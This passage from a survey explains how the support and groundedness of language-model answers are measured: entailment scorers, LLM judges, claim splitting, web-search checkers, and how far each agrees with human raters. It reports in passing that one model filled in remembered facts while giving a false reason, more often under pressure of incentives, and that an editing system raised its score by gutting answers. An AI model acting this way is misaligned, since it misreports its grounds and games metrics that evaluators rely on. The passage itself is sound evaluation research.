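People also rated the texts that Gao and colleagues scored automatically. For answers by PaLM, a Google language model, with evidence that RARR had found, the automatic score was 45.6% and the human score was 35.4%. With evidence from another system's search, the automatic score for the same answers was 39.5% and the human score was 18.3%. The automatic scorer overestimated support both times, and it put the two sets of evidence only 6 points apart, compared with 17 points in the human ratings. This may be partly because people gave each sentence 1 or 0, whereas a sentence with an entailment probability of 0.4 still adds 0.4 to the automatic total.

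Other scorers split the answer into separate claims and check each one:

$$\text{claim score} = \frac{\text{claims that the context supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Scoring each claim separately gives a finer measure than the three labels in TREC 2024, but the score depends on how the answer is split into claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives the example "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", where the source supports only the prison term. Their rule-based program left this as one claim, which scores 0 out of 1. Splitting it into two claims would have given a score of 1 out of 2.

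Language models often do both the splitting and the checking, as in RAGAS, a popular evaluation framework. Muller, Loison and colleagues (2025), in *GroUSE*, ran RAGAS with GPT-4 on an answer about Pluto and Neptune that included some irrelevant history, all of it faithful to the documents. Annotators gave the answer a 1, but RAGAS gave it 0.75. DeepEval, a second framework with a similar definition and the same GPT-4 judge, passed and failed different tests from RAGAS, which Muller and colleagues attribute to DeepEval's prompts. Published "faithfulness" scores may therefore not be comparable even if they use the same formula and judge.

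A language-model judge can also score an answer without splitting it first. The evaluator puts the question, answer and context in a prompt and asks for a label or a number between 0 and 1. This is the most flexible kind of scorer, and its behavior is the hardest to predict from its description.

### Early agreement on whole systems

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known early evidence for automatic scoring. In its task, a system returns a short answer and one Wikipedia paragraph that should support it. Five people rated each answer under Rashkin and colleagues' protocol, on 1,000 questions per system. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters also judged whether the paragraph supported the answer, with a probability of at least 0.5 counting as support. The resulting score is called AutoAIS.

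Across the systems, the correlation with the human scores was 0.96 for AutoAIS and 0.45 for exact match. Exact match did badly partly because it does not depend on the cited paragraph. For example, two of the systems gave the same answers, so both had an exact match of 53.3%, but they chose their paragraphs differently. People found support for 51.0% of one system's answers and 63.3% of the other's.

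AutoAIS agreed with human labels much less on single answers, and the agreement varied from system to system. Bohnet and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing systems during development and warn against relying on its scores for individual answers.

The two results are compatible. When the detection rate $s$ and false-positive rate $f$ are the same for every system, the observed share, $f + (s-f)p$, rises linearly with the true share $p$, so the correlation between them is 1. This is true even for a poor scorer with $s = 0.7$ and $f = 0.3$, which misjudges 30% of individual answers. A correlation of 0.96 across systems is therefore weak evidence of how often the scorer is right.

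It can also hide errors in particular comparisons. Bohnet and colleagues took one set of PaLM answers and found paragraphs for them with BM25, which matches words, and with GTR, which compares learned representations of meaning. AutoAIS scored the GTR results 5.7 points higher than the BM25 results (48.5% to 42.8%). Human raters scored them only 1.6 points higher (49.4% to 47.8%), and each human score had a standard error of 1.6 points.

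The scorer became less reliable when it also chose the evidence. Bohnet and colleagues used AutoAIS to pick the best of 50 retrieved paragraphs, which raised the best system's human score from 65.5% to 71.4%. But human raters scored the modified systems lower than expected from their AutoAIS scores. The highest-scoring of 50 paragraphs is often one the scorer has overrated. If a scorer wrongly accepted just 2% of unsupporting paragraphs, and its mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one out of 50 about 64% of the time. Bohnet and colleagues left AutoAIS scores for these systems out of their results, and any evaluator who uses a scorer inside a system needs a different scorer to test that system.

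### The same scorers on different datasets

All of those correlations come from one set of questions. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested whether a scorer that does well on one dataset also does well on another. They used 1,610 items from AttributionBench, which combines four datasets in which people labeled whether the cited evidence supports each generated answer.

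The comparison covered eight scorers. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. MiniLM and MPNet turn each text into a vector and measure the angle between the vectors, and a blend averages word overlap with MiniLM. BERTScore matches individual words by the vectors that a language model gives them in context. The other three are trained to judge support: a general entailment model trained on the MNLI dataset, an entailment model also trained on FEVER's fact-checking claims, and MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents.

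The table gives each scorer's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The means are calculated from the published figures.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.70 |
| MiniLM | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.74 |
| MPNet | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.618 | 0.73 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.75 |
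| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 | 0.75 |
| General entailment | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | 0.71 |
| FEVER entailment | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.75 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.77 |

Of the eight scorers, the general entailment model was the best on AttributedQA, which has short answers, but close to chance on LFQA, which has long ones. BERTScore was second-worst on AttributedQA and best on LFQA. Of the 28 pairs of scorers, 23 were in the opposite order on the two datasets (Kendall's tau −0.64, p = 0.031). A difference in difficulty alone would have lowered all the scores on the harder dataset without reversing their order.

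Ding and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse but didn't find it. They doubled the amount of text the model could read, and its AUROC on LFQA stayed at 0.527. Long answers don't explain the collapse either, because the same model had the highest AUROC of the eight (0.800) on HAGRID, a separate set of 2,150 items with long answers.

Long evidence is a more plausible explanation. Passages in LFQA average 321 words, against 103 in AttributedQA, and HAGRID's are short quotations. But length can't be the whole explanation, because among passages of similar length (89 to 180 words), the model had an AUROC of 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. Entailment itself isn't the problem either, since the FEVER model and MiniCheck did much better on LFQA.

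The scorers' ranking changed again on VitaminC, a dataset of 4,000 short fact-checking claims. The FEVER model reached 0.894 and the two other trained scorers about 0.81, while none of the rest exceeded 0.63. The claims are edited, and a small edit can reverse a claim's meaning while leaving most of its words unchanged. BERTScore, which scored highest on LFQA, came last with 0.596.

Ding and colleagues counted a scorer as transferable only if it was within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on all four datasets. No scorer met this demanding standard, though MiniCheck came fairly close. It was between 0.020 and 0.057 below the best scorer on each dataset. Ding and colleagues calculated its average loss, which they call regret, as 0.044. On LFQA, its gap to BERTScore could be due to chance (p = 0.127).

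Ding and colleagues repeated the test on eight more datasets with 7,336 items. Four different scorers scored highest on at least one dataset. The general entailment model looks like a risky default because its results ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. MiniCheck scored highest on four datasets and was never more than 0.10 behind the best scorer. The benchmark that supplied these datasets comes from the same paper as MiniCheck, so it may suit MiniCheck better than an independent collection would, but MiniCheck still looks like a reasonable default.

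### Choosing a scorer before seeing the data

An evaluator with a new dataset can't look up the best scorer for it. Ding and colleagues simulated this by setting aside one of the four datasets, choosing the scorer with the highest average on the other three, and measuring how far it fell short of the best scorer on the one set aside. The individual rows below are calculated from the AUROCs.

| Dataset set aside | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Regret |
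|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | General entailment | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average regret was 0.172, much worse than MiniCheck's 0.044 and worse than using the general entailment model throughout (about 0.11). When LFQA was the missing dataset, results on the other three did not indicate that the entailment model would fail. A more cautious rule, which minimises the largest loss on the known datasets, led to the same four choices.

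The comparison with MiniCheck is a little unfair, because its low regret was visible only after all four datasets had been scored. Someone choosing a scorer from results on three of the datasets would have picked MiniCheck in only two of the four cases. With four datasets, one bad choice also accounts for more than half of the total regret. The test is still a good argument for Ding and colleagues' recommendation to have people label a sample of the target data and choose the scorer on that sample.

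Labelling costs money, so some evaluators create unsupported examples by altering supported ones. In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) started with answers that legal professionals had checked against the retrieved documents, then had GPT-4o introduce subtle errors. In one original answer, the duty to preserve evidence ends when the litigation is resolved or the party no longer anticipates any. GPT-4o changed the second condition to the party filing a motion to dismiss. Their best method separated original from altered answers with a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the two classes) of 0.8. That score measures how well the method detects GPT-4o's edits. Real systems may make other mistakes, such as adding a whole unsupported paragraph, and nobody rated a sample of those for comparison.

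### A prompted judge on the same data

Ding and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rate support from 0 to 1 on 120 items from each of the four datasets. It returned a usable score for 408 of the 480. In the middle column below, each unscored item counts as a neutral 0.50.

| Dataset | Judge, scored items | Judge, all items | Best of the eight scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.904 |
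| LFQA | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.794 | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| ExpertQA | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.618 |

The judge's AUROC didn't drop sharply on any dataset. With about 100 scored items per dataset, chance could move each AUROC up or down by roughly 0.06 to 0.10, so small differences between the judge and the other scorers mean little. Ding and colleagues call ExpertQA underspecified because all eight scorers did poorly on it, but the judge's higher score suggests that the labels contain information the other scorers missed.

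The test may understate the judge's ability, because the prompt cut the evidence off after 1,500 characters and the average LFQA passage is longer than that, at 321 words. But 15% of the judge's scores are missing, which could make it look better than it is if it tended to fail on hard items. The judge also cost about 100 times as much as the other scorers, and its answers could change from one run to the next.

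Adding a second judge from another company doesn't remove the need for human labels. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items as supported or not. The two models agreed closely (kappa 0.83), but each agreed only moderately with people (about 0.47). Claude matched the human label on 93% of AttributedQA items and 58% of ExpertQA items, and GPT-5.4 on 88% and 63%. Two judges can share a standard that differs from the human raters' standard, just as the raters in Rashkin and colleagues' study shared one that differed from the experts'.

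### Unit tests for judges

An average over ordinary answers can hide particular mistakes by an automatic judge, so Muller and colleagues wrote GroUSE, a collection of 144 tests for those mistakes. It has nine sets of sixteen tests. The tests in a set share a question, with small changes to the documents or the answer, and each test has a known range of acceptable scores. In one type of test, the answer distorts a fact from the documents. In others, the answer cites the wrong document or omits a citation, and the judge should mark it as unfaithful. Several types contain flawless answers to catch judges that are too strict.

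The table shows the share of tests each judge passed, both for faithfulness, which covers support and citations, and for all six qualities that GroUSE measures. The last column shows each judge's agreement with GPT-4's faithfulness verdicts on 200 other answers, as an F1 score.

| Judge | Faithfulness tests passed | All tests passed | Agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 95.5% | 96.2% | |
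| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 95.0% | |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 85.5% | |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 83.3% | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.6% | 79.2% | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.1% | 71.2% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, single prompt | 56.9% | 39.9% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on GPT-4's verdicts | 52.8% | 81.4% | 0.57 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 38.2% | 52.8% | 0.55 |

These models are old, but the table still gives reason for caution about validating a cheap judge by its agreement with an expensive one, as developers often do. Prometheus 2 7B, a model built for evaluation, agreed more closely with GPT-4 than GPT-3.5 did, but passed far fewer of the faithfulness tests. Muller and colleagues conclude that agreement with GPT-4 is an incomplete measure of a judge.

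They also report that training on GPT-4's verdicts greatly improved Llama 3 8B. Its total pass rate rose, but its pass rate for faithfulness fell slightly, from 56.9% to 52.8%. The gains were in judging other qualities, such as whether the answer was complete and whether the question was answerable. Anyone using the total to choose a judge of support would therefore have picked the version that did slightly worse on faithfulness.

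The pass rates are probably higher than the same judges would achieve in ordinary use, because the prompts included a correct reference answer and Muller and colleagues refined them on a practice set covering the same sixteen types. The tests also concentrate on extreme cases, so they can't measure how a judge grades a mostly supported answer.

### Judges that supply missing support from memory

Two of GroUSE's test types use documents that contain absurd information, which the answer repeats correctly. The answer should get full marks, but a judge that relies on its own knowledge instead of the documents will mark it down. These tests cover only cases where the documents contradict what the judge knows. In Wang and Song's annotation experiments, the models always followed the text in such cases, but one of them filled gaps in the text from memory.

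Wang and Song found that GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled in facts it remembered about famous people when the text did not contain them. One text mentioned Sheryl Crow's fondness for walking and her vegetable patch but not her work. The model labelled her an entertainer, and its stated reason was that the text identifies her as one. It filled in the remembered occupation for 17.0% of the famous names, the age bracket for 14.9% and the country for 6.8%, but never did so when the same texts used invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash returned "cannot determine" every time.

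The instructions made a large difference. When Wang and Song warned that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would be removed, the rate for occupations rose to 25.7%. A promised bonus for every specific label raised it to 29.3%. A model that equates accuracy with truth can satisfy the warning by using information from its training, even though the warning seems to ask for care.

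This was an annotation task, not a test of judging another system's answers. But a judge model that has learned the film's history might accept the Navarone footnote as support for the answer "The Guns of Navarone". It would make this mistake mostly on correct answers about well-known subjects, so its false-positive rate would be higher for systems that answer more questions correctly from memory.

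Wang and Song tested two remedies in the annotation task. They either replaced the name with a placeholder or added a sentence saying that the person in the text might only share a name with someone famous. Each remedy reduced the rate to zero for occupation, age and country. Masking the name would carry over to judging support more naturally than the reminder, as long as the evaluator used the same placeholder in the question, answer and context, but whether it would help there is untested.

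### Scores that rise when the answer shrinks

A claim score improves when a system deletes its unsupported claims, which is usually what an evaluator wants, but also when it deletes nearly everything. Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could get a perfect score by replacing an answer with the text of any retrieved document, since a document always supports itself.

EFEC, one of the editing programs they tested, did something similar without being instructed to. The original answer had two sentences about an Indian pay commission, and the second gave the wrong year for its report, so the score was 50%. EFEC cut the answer to one sentence giving the year the commission was created. This raised the score to 100%, but the answer no longer mentioned the commission's chairman or its report. On PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, EFEC raised the human support score from 35.4% to 48.3%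 but kept the original meaning in only 16% of them. RARR's own editor reached 43.4% and kept the meaning in 90%. Gao and colleagues therefore report a preservation score alongside the support score.

Mulakkayala and colleagues measured the same trade-off on RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported parts of each answer. A detector flagged 916 answers as containing unsupported content. A second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. Claims with a probability below 0.5 went to one of three repair methods. The first deleted the claim, the second replaced it with a fragment of the source where possible, and the third tried to rewrite it. Three language-model judges labelled the results, counting an answer as hallucinated if they found at least one unsupported part.

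All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. With the main judge, deletion lowered the share of hallucinated answers by 39.2 percentage points and kept 64.3% of the text, while rewriting lowered it by 28.4 points and kept 80.1%. These results don't show that deletion is the better repair, because a shorter answer has less text for a judge to flag, correctly or not, and nobody measured whether the remaining text still answered the question.

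Before any repair, the three judges also labelled as hallucinated 74.4%, 78.4% and 97.7% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. Their agreement with the human labels was weak (kappas of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.03). Their shared ranking of the methods is therefore more believable than the size of any reduction.

### Why so many clean answers were edited

The repair program edited 83.5% of the clean answers it received, about 147 of 176. The detector had flagged these 176 by mistake and had correctly left another 1,581 unflagged, so the program edited about 8% of all the clean answers in the test set.

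Even so, the claim checker should have rescued most of the 176, since it was good by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.881 against the human labels. The trouble came from the threshold and from how rare unsupported claims were. Of the 6,921 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human labels, 1,206 were unsupported. The checker flagged 1,035 of these, a recall of 86%, but it also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 supported claims, or 27%. Because supported claims were nearly five times as common, most of the flags were false, and precision was only 0.401.

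Small errors per claim become large errors per answer. The answers averaged 8.7 claims each. If a checker wrongly flags each supported claim with probability 0.27, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one in a clean answer is:

$$1 - (1-0.27)^{8.7} \approx 0.94$$

The observed 83.5% is somewhat lower, probably because the mistakes cluster in certain answers. An evaluator using this checker to report the share of answers with any unsupported claim would conclude that almost every long answer was faulty. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would have helped only a little, raising precision to 0.464 while recall fell to 79%.

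AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common unsupported claims are, so a scorer chosen by AUROC still needs a threshold set on labelled examples from the kind of data it will score. The checker's median support probability was 0.97 for summaries and 0.56 for question answering, so a single cut-off at 0.5 sent half of the question-answering claims to repair and a third of the summary claims.

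Some of the "false" flags may be correct, because RAGTruth's annotators could have overlooked unsupported statements, as FEVER's annotators overlooked evidence. Mulakkayala and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the edits to clean answers removed errors the annotators had missed or damaged good text.

### Support that did not predict correctness

Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, expected a support score to also identify wrong answers from a system that answers questions about scientific papers and cites the pages it used. A language model compared each answer with the text of its cited pages, with instructions to reject anything true but not stated there. It found support for 39 of 67 answers.

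| | Supported, correct | Unsupported, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | 22 of 25 (88%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Free-form answers | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

Unsupported answers were correct slightly more often than supported ones in the multiple-choice format and less often in the free-form format, but both differences are small enough to be chance. An earlier version of the system seemed to show the expected link between support and correctness, but the final version did not.

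The model that judged whether answers were supported was the same one that had written them, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. The judge also received only the extracted text of each page, while the system could look at images of tables and figures. An answer that the system read correctly from a graph could therefore count as unsupported. On multiple-choice questions, the system could also reach the right answer by elimination, without any page that states it.

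Chauhan considered blocking every answer that failed the check. Multiple-choice accuracy would have fallen from 90.2% to 53.7%, because the check would have withheld 15 correct answers and only one wrong one. The competition scored a blank as a wrong answer, so he kept the check running but let the answers that failed it through.

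## Searching for evidence when none is supplied

All the scorers described so far compare an answer with a text that someone has already chosen. An evaluator who has only a question and an answer must find a text first. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each make sense on their own.
2. Search the web, Wikipedia or another large collection for sources that bear on each claim.
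3. Judge whether those sources support the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts, usually as the share of claims with support.

### One answer, two claims

Suppose a system answers the TriviaQA question about the commando film with "The Dodecanese Campaign inspired *The Guns of Navarone*, a 1961 film by J. Lee Thompson". The answer contains two claims, one about the film's inspiration and one about its year and director. The excerpt that Joshi and colleagues print supports the first, and the footnote's passage supports the second. The answer scores 2/2 if the search finds both passages, but 1/2 if it finds only the footnote's passage.

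The table shows what else can happen when the search finds only the footnote.

| What happens | Claims supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims, accurate judge | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Two claims, but the judge remembers the film's history | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Year and director become separate claims | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Answer not split, strict judge | 0 of 1 | 0.00 |
| Answer not split, judge accepts partial evidence | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
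| System leaves out the claim about the campaign | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |

Errors in splitting an answer into claims can be rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. A search can't check a claim such as "It was released in 1961" without knowing what "it" refers to. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that leaving compound claims whole led to claims passing on partial evidence, as in the fifth row. It also describes a judge that accepted outdated sources.

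*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the familiar problem in the last row, where the score rises when the answer gets shorter.

Search errors can be added to the earlier formula for the observed share. Let $p$ be the share of claims that some source in the collection supports, and $r$ the probability that the search finds such a source. As before, $s$ is the judge's detection rate when it has the evidence, and $f$ is its false-positive rate when it doesn't. Then:

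$$o = p\,[\,rs + (1-r)f\,] + (1-p)f = f + r(s-f)\,p$$

With $p=0.9$, $r=0.8$, $s=0.95$ and $f=0.05$, the observed share is 0.70. The evaluator would report that 30% of the claims lack support, when the true figure is 10%. Because the judge is good, most of that error comes from the search, even though the search succeeds four times out of five. The error can also distort comparisons between systems, because $r$ is probably lower for a system that writes about obscure subjects.

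### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularised this approach in *FActScore*. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to split each biography into short claims and check the claims against Wikipedia. Each biography gets a claim score, with Wikipedia in place of the context, and FActScore is the average score over the prompts that the model didn't decline.

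The definition assumes that whether the source supports a claim is never debatable, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, scored 71.5%.

Claims irrelevant to the prompt count as failures. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results, and leaving those claims out would raise its score to about 85%. The score doesn't penalize declining to answer or omitting information. For example, one biography of Mary I of England was highly accurate but didn't explain how she returned to the line of succession. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

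They also automated the checking. A program retrieved Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a language model judged whether the claim was true. The abstract gives an "error rate" below 2%, which is the gap between the automatic and human average scores, not the share of claims misjudged. Some of the gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Automatic checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
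| LLaMA with passages | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA with passages, plus a word-probability check | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Random verdicts | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |

No single checker kept its error below 2 points for all three systems, so the headline figure depends on choosing the best checker for each one. Random verdicts came closer to InstructGPT's score than LLaMA with passages did, because the true score was near 50%. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than LLaMA with the extra check, but the latter's mistakes cancelled out more.

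Wei, Yang and colleagues extended the idea to the whole web in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the short extracts that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

### When the search finds no support

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that the freelancers had labelled unsupported. Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another 7 were missing from pages that should have mentioned them if they were true, and 5 were subjective. Three were annotation errors, typically because the freelancer had looked only at the person's own page. For example, one claim was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which the newspaper's page mentions but his own doesn't.

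Even people with access to the right collection missed supporting evidence it contained. Wikipedia also omits many true facts, particularly about little-known people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. Most of that drop may be a real decline in accuracy, but shorter Wikipedia pages could account for some of it.

An evaluator can at least distinguish a contradicted claim from one that lacks evidence. *ElementCheck* (2026) has a language model label each claim "support", "refute" or "not enough evidence" after a Google search. However, the third label applies both when the results don't verify part of the claim and when some results support a part that others contradict.

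A verdict of "not enough evidence" can also occur when the judge has the evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the annotated evidence for 293 claims through an automatic fact-checker that used a 9-billion-parameter language model. They started with small collections that contained little except the annotators' evidence. The fact-checker returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. For 33 of these, the judge had received the complete annotated evidence. Of the 33, the judge itself returned "not enough information" for 15, and validation rules overturned its verdict for the other 18.

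One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours them, and the model's written reasoning concluded that this refuted the claim. But the model entered "supported" as its verdict, and a rule changed that to "not enough information" because the verdict had no supporting passage. A better search could not have prevented this error, since the search had already found the refuting sentence.

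Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the same claims against much larger collections, including all of Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset. The complete evidence reached the judge for 109 of the 128 Wikipedia claims with annotated evidence, down from 127 before. Most of the lost accuracy on Wikipedia came from the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The fact-checker now gave a definite verdict on 48 of them. Some of these verdicts may be right, because annotators are known to have missed evidence in this kind of dataset.

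The third dataset, AVeriTeC, contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. Pavlíček and colleagues searched an archive that held every cited page for only 39 of the 99 claims whose annotations cite web pages, so no search of it could have recovered all the annotators' sources for the other 60. They had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so its accuracy on new claims may differ.

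### Reading the whole source

SAFE's searches return extracts, and the sentence that supports a claim may be elsewhere on the page. For *HALLUHARD*, Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens the sources, including PDFs. It runs up to five searches for each claim and stops once it has enough evidence. A program then selects the most relevant blocks of text, up to about 1,500 words, for the judge to read. A claim passes only if the cited source exists and its content supports the claim.

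To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours extracting and checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the students.

| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
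| Full-text judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The full-text judge beat SAFE on content by only six or seven claims. Missing context caused about half of the cases where the judge was right and SAFE was wrong. In one, SAFE rejected a claim about leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, because the extracts showed only that the cited article was a general review. The full article discusses the point explicitly. The remaining cases came from differences in how closely each method required the wording to match, which the two students also disagreed about.

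The judge can open a full source only if its search finds it. A person checked 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% on whether the source existed and 86% on its content. Errors about existence most often occurred because the search returned too little. For example, the judge rejected a genuine citation to *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice* because it found the opinion but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. Under its instructions, the judge counts a source it can't identify as a hallucination, but not a page it can't open for technical reasons.

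The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and an automatic user asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. For two models from late 2025, web search lowered the average hallucination rate across the four fields: from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. These averages mix two units, because programming answers pass or fail as a whole.

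On research questions, 52.6% of GPT-5.2's claims failed even with web search, but only 6.4% had a bad reference. Claude's rates were 29.6% and 7.0%. In most failures, then, the models cited a real source that did not support the claim. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble opening PDFs and so couldn't check details in the papers they cited.

Older tests give much lower rates. OpenAI reported between 0.6% and 5.7% for five of its models with web browsing on FActScore and LongFact, the prompts released with SAFE. Those prompts tend to be about well-documented subjects and don't require a citation for every claim, so the difference is weak evidence that one set of models is better.

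To limit the advantage of short answers, Fan and colleagues checked at most five randomly chosen claims per answer. This keeps long answers from dominating the total, but a model that makes only easy claims still gets a better score.

Their formal definition also differs from what they measure. They define an output as hallucinated if neither the model's stored knowledge nor its context supports it. Nobody can list everything a model has stored, so they check its citations instead. A model that has learned a true fact but attributes it to the wrong paper therefore counts as hallucinating. Fan and colleagues treat a verified quotation as evidence that the model drew on the cited document, but a model can produce its answer first and then find a matching source.

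### Searching the training data

Searching the text on which a model trained is a more direct way to look for the origin of a claim. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, did this for four families of open models. Each model wrote long answers to questions using documents supplied in its context. For every sentence in an answer, Stolfo searched a training corpus for the five passages closest in meaning. An entailment model judged whether any of those passages, or any document in the context, supported the sentence, so each sentence was classed as supported by the context only, the training data only, both or neither.

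For Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, about 44% of the sentences had support in at least one of the two places. Among answers that contained at least one gold answer, nearly half of the sentences had support in neither place. For Falcon 180B, the largest model tested, the share of unsupported sentences in such answers was about 25%. These are older models, and they often mixed correct answers with invented details. When asked which bodies of water surround Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, Pythia correctly named the Pacific Ocean and the Gulf of California, but falsely added that the gulf connects the Pacific to the Atlantic.

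Some of the "neither" sentences may have had support that the search missed. The corpora were too large for the entailment model to compare every passage with every sentence, and the method can't combine facts from two passages. Stolfo read 50 unsupported sentences and found false information in 40, which suggests that most really were unsupported, although a false sentence can have support too because training data contains errors. Judging from this sample, sentences without a detected falsehood could plausibly make up 11% to 33% of the unsupported sentences, and some of them may well have support somewhere in the corpus.

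For Falcon and another family, MPT, Stolfo searched a public web corpus called C4 instead of the models' training data. C4 makes up about 60% of MPT's training data but only resembles Falcon's, so a match for Falcon doesn't even show that the model trained on that passage.

When the corpus searched is the one the model was trained on, a match shows that the model could have learned the claim from that text, but not that it retained the claim or used it in the answer. Testing that directly would require retraining the model without any passage that makes the claim, which is rarely practical. The matched passage may also not fully support the claim. For example, Pythia generated the claim that the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona, "will be finished in 2026", and the entailment model accepted as support a training passage that gave 2026 only as a goal.

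### Searching again before rejecting a claim

An evaluator can reduce errors from missed support by searching again whenever a claim appears to have none. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* while testing systems that answer questions about long past conversations. They used 240 questions to compare three other systems with their own, QEMem, which collects evidence from stored memories before it answers.

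A language-model judge checked each claim in an answer against passages from the original conversation. If a claim lacked evidence, a second search looked through the conversation for evidence on that claim before the judge gave its final label. A conversation is finite, so this search is more likely to be thorough than a web search, although Li and colleagues say it can still miss evidence. They don't report how many claims the second search changed from unsupported to supported, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

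An answer counted as fully supported only if every checkable claim in it had support. QEMem reached 77.7%, against 62.2% for a system called NEMORI, but NEMORI's answers were much longer. If each claim has support with probability $q$, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ claims is fully supported with probability:

$$q^n$$

The "expected" column below gives the result of this formula for each system's average number of claims. The "core claims" column counts only the claims that make up the answer itself, without added explanation.

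| System | Claims per answer | Claims supported | Fully supported, expected | Fully supported, measured | Core claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMem | 2.73 | 89.6% | 74% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| SimpleMem | 2.38 | 93.3% | 85% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| NEMORI | 4.90 | 91.2% | 64% | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| MemR³ | 5.75 | 92.5% | 64% | 66.4% | 75.8% |

The expected figures are close to the measured ones, even though the formula ignores differences between answers. QEMem had the lowest share of supported claims, so its expected lead over NEMORI comes entirely from writing fewer claims. When Li and colleagues counted only core claims, the lead shrank from 15.5 points to 2.6, and the remaining lead could be due to chance. They conclude that the results don't show QEMem's individual claims to be more reliable.

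Users may still want shorter answers with fewer unsupported additions. But a developer who read only the 15.5-point gain might credit the evidence-gathering method with an improvement that an instruction to be brief could have produced. The judge was also wrong in nine of the 29 disputed cases that Li and colleagues inspected by hand.

### Evidence the system had when it answered

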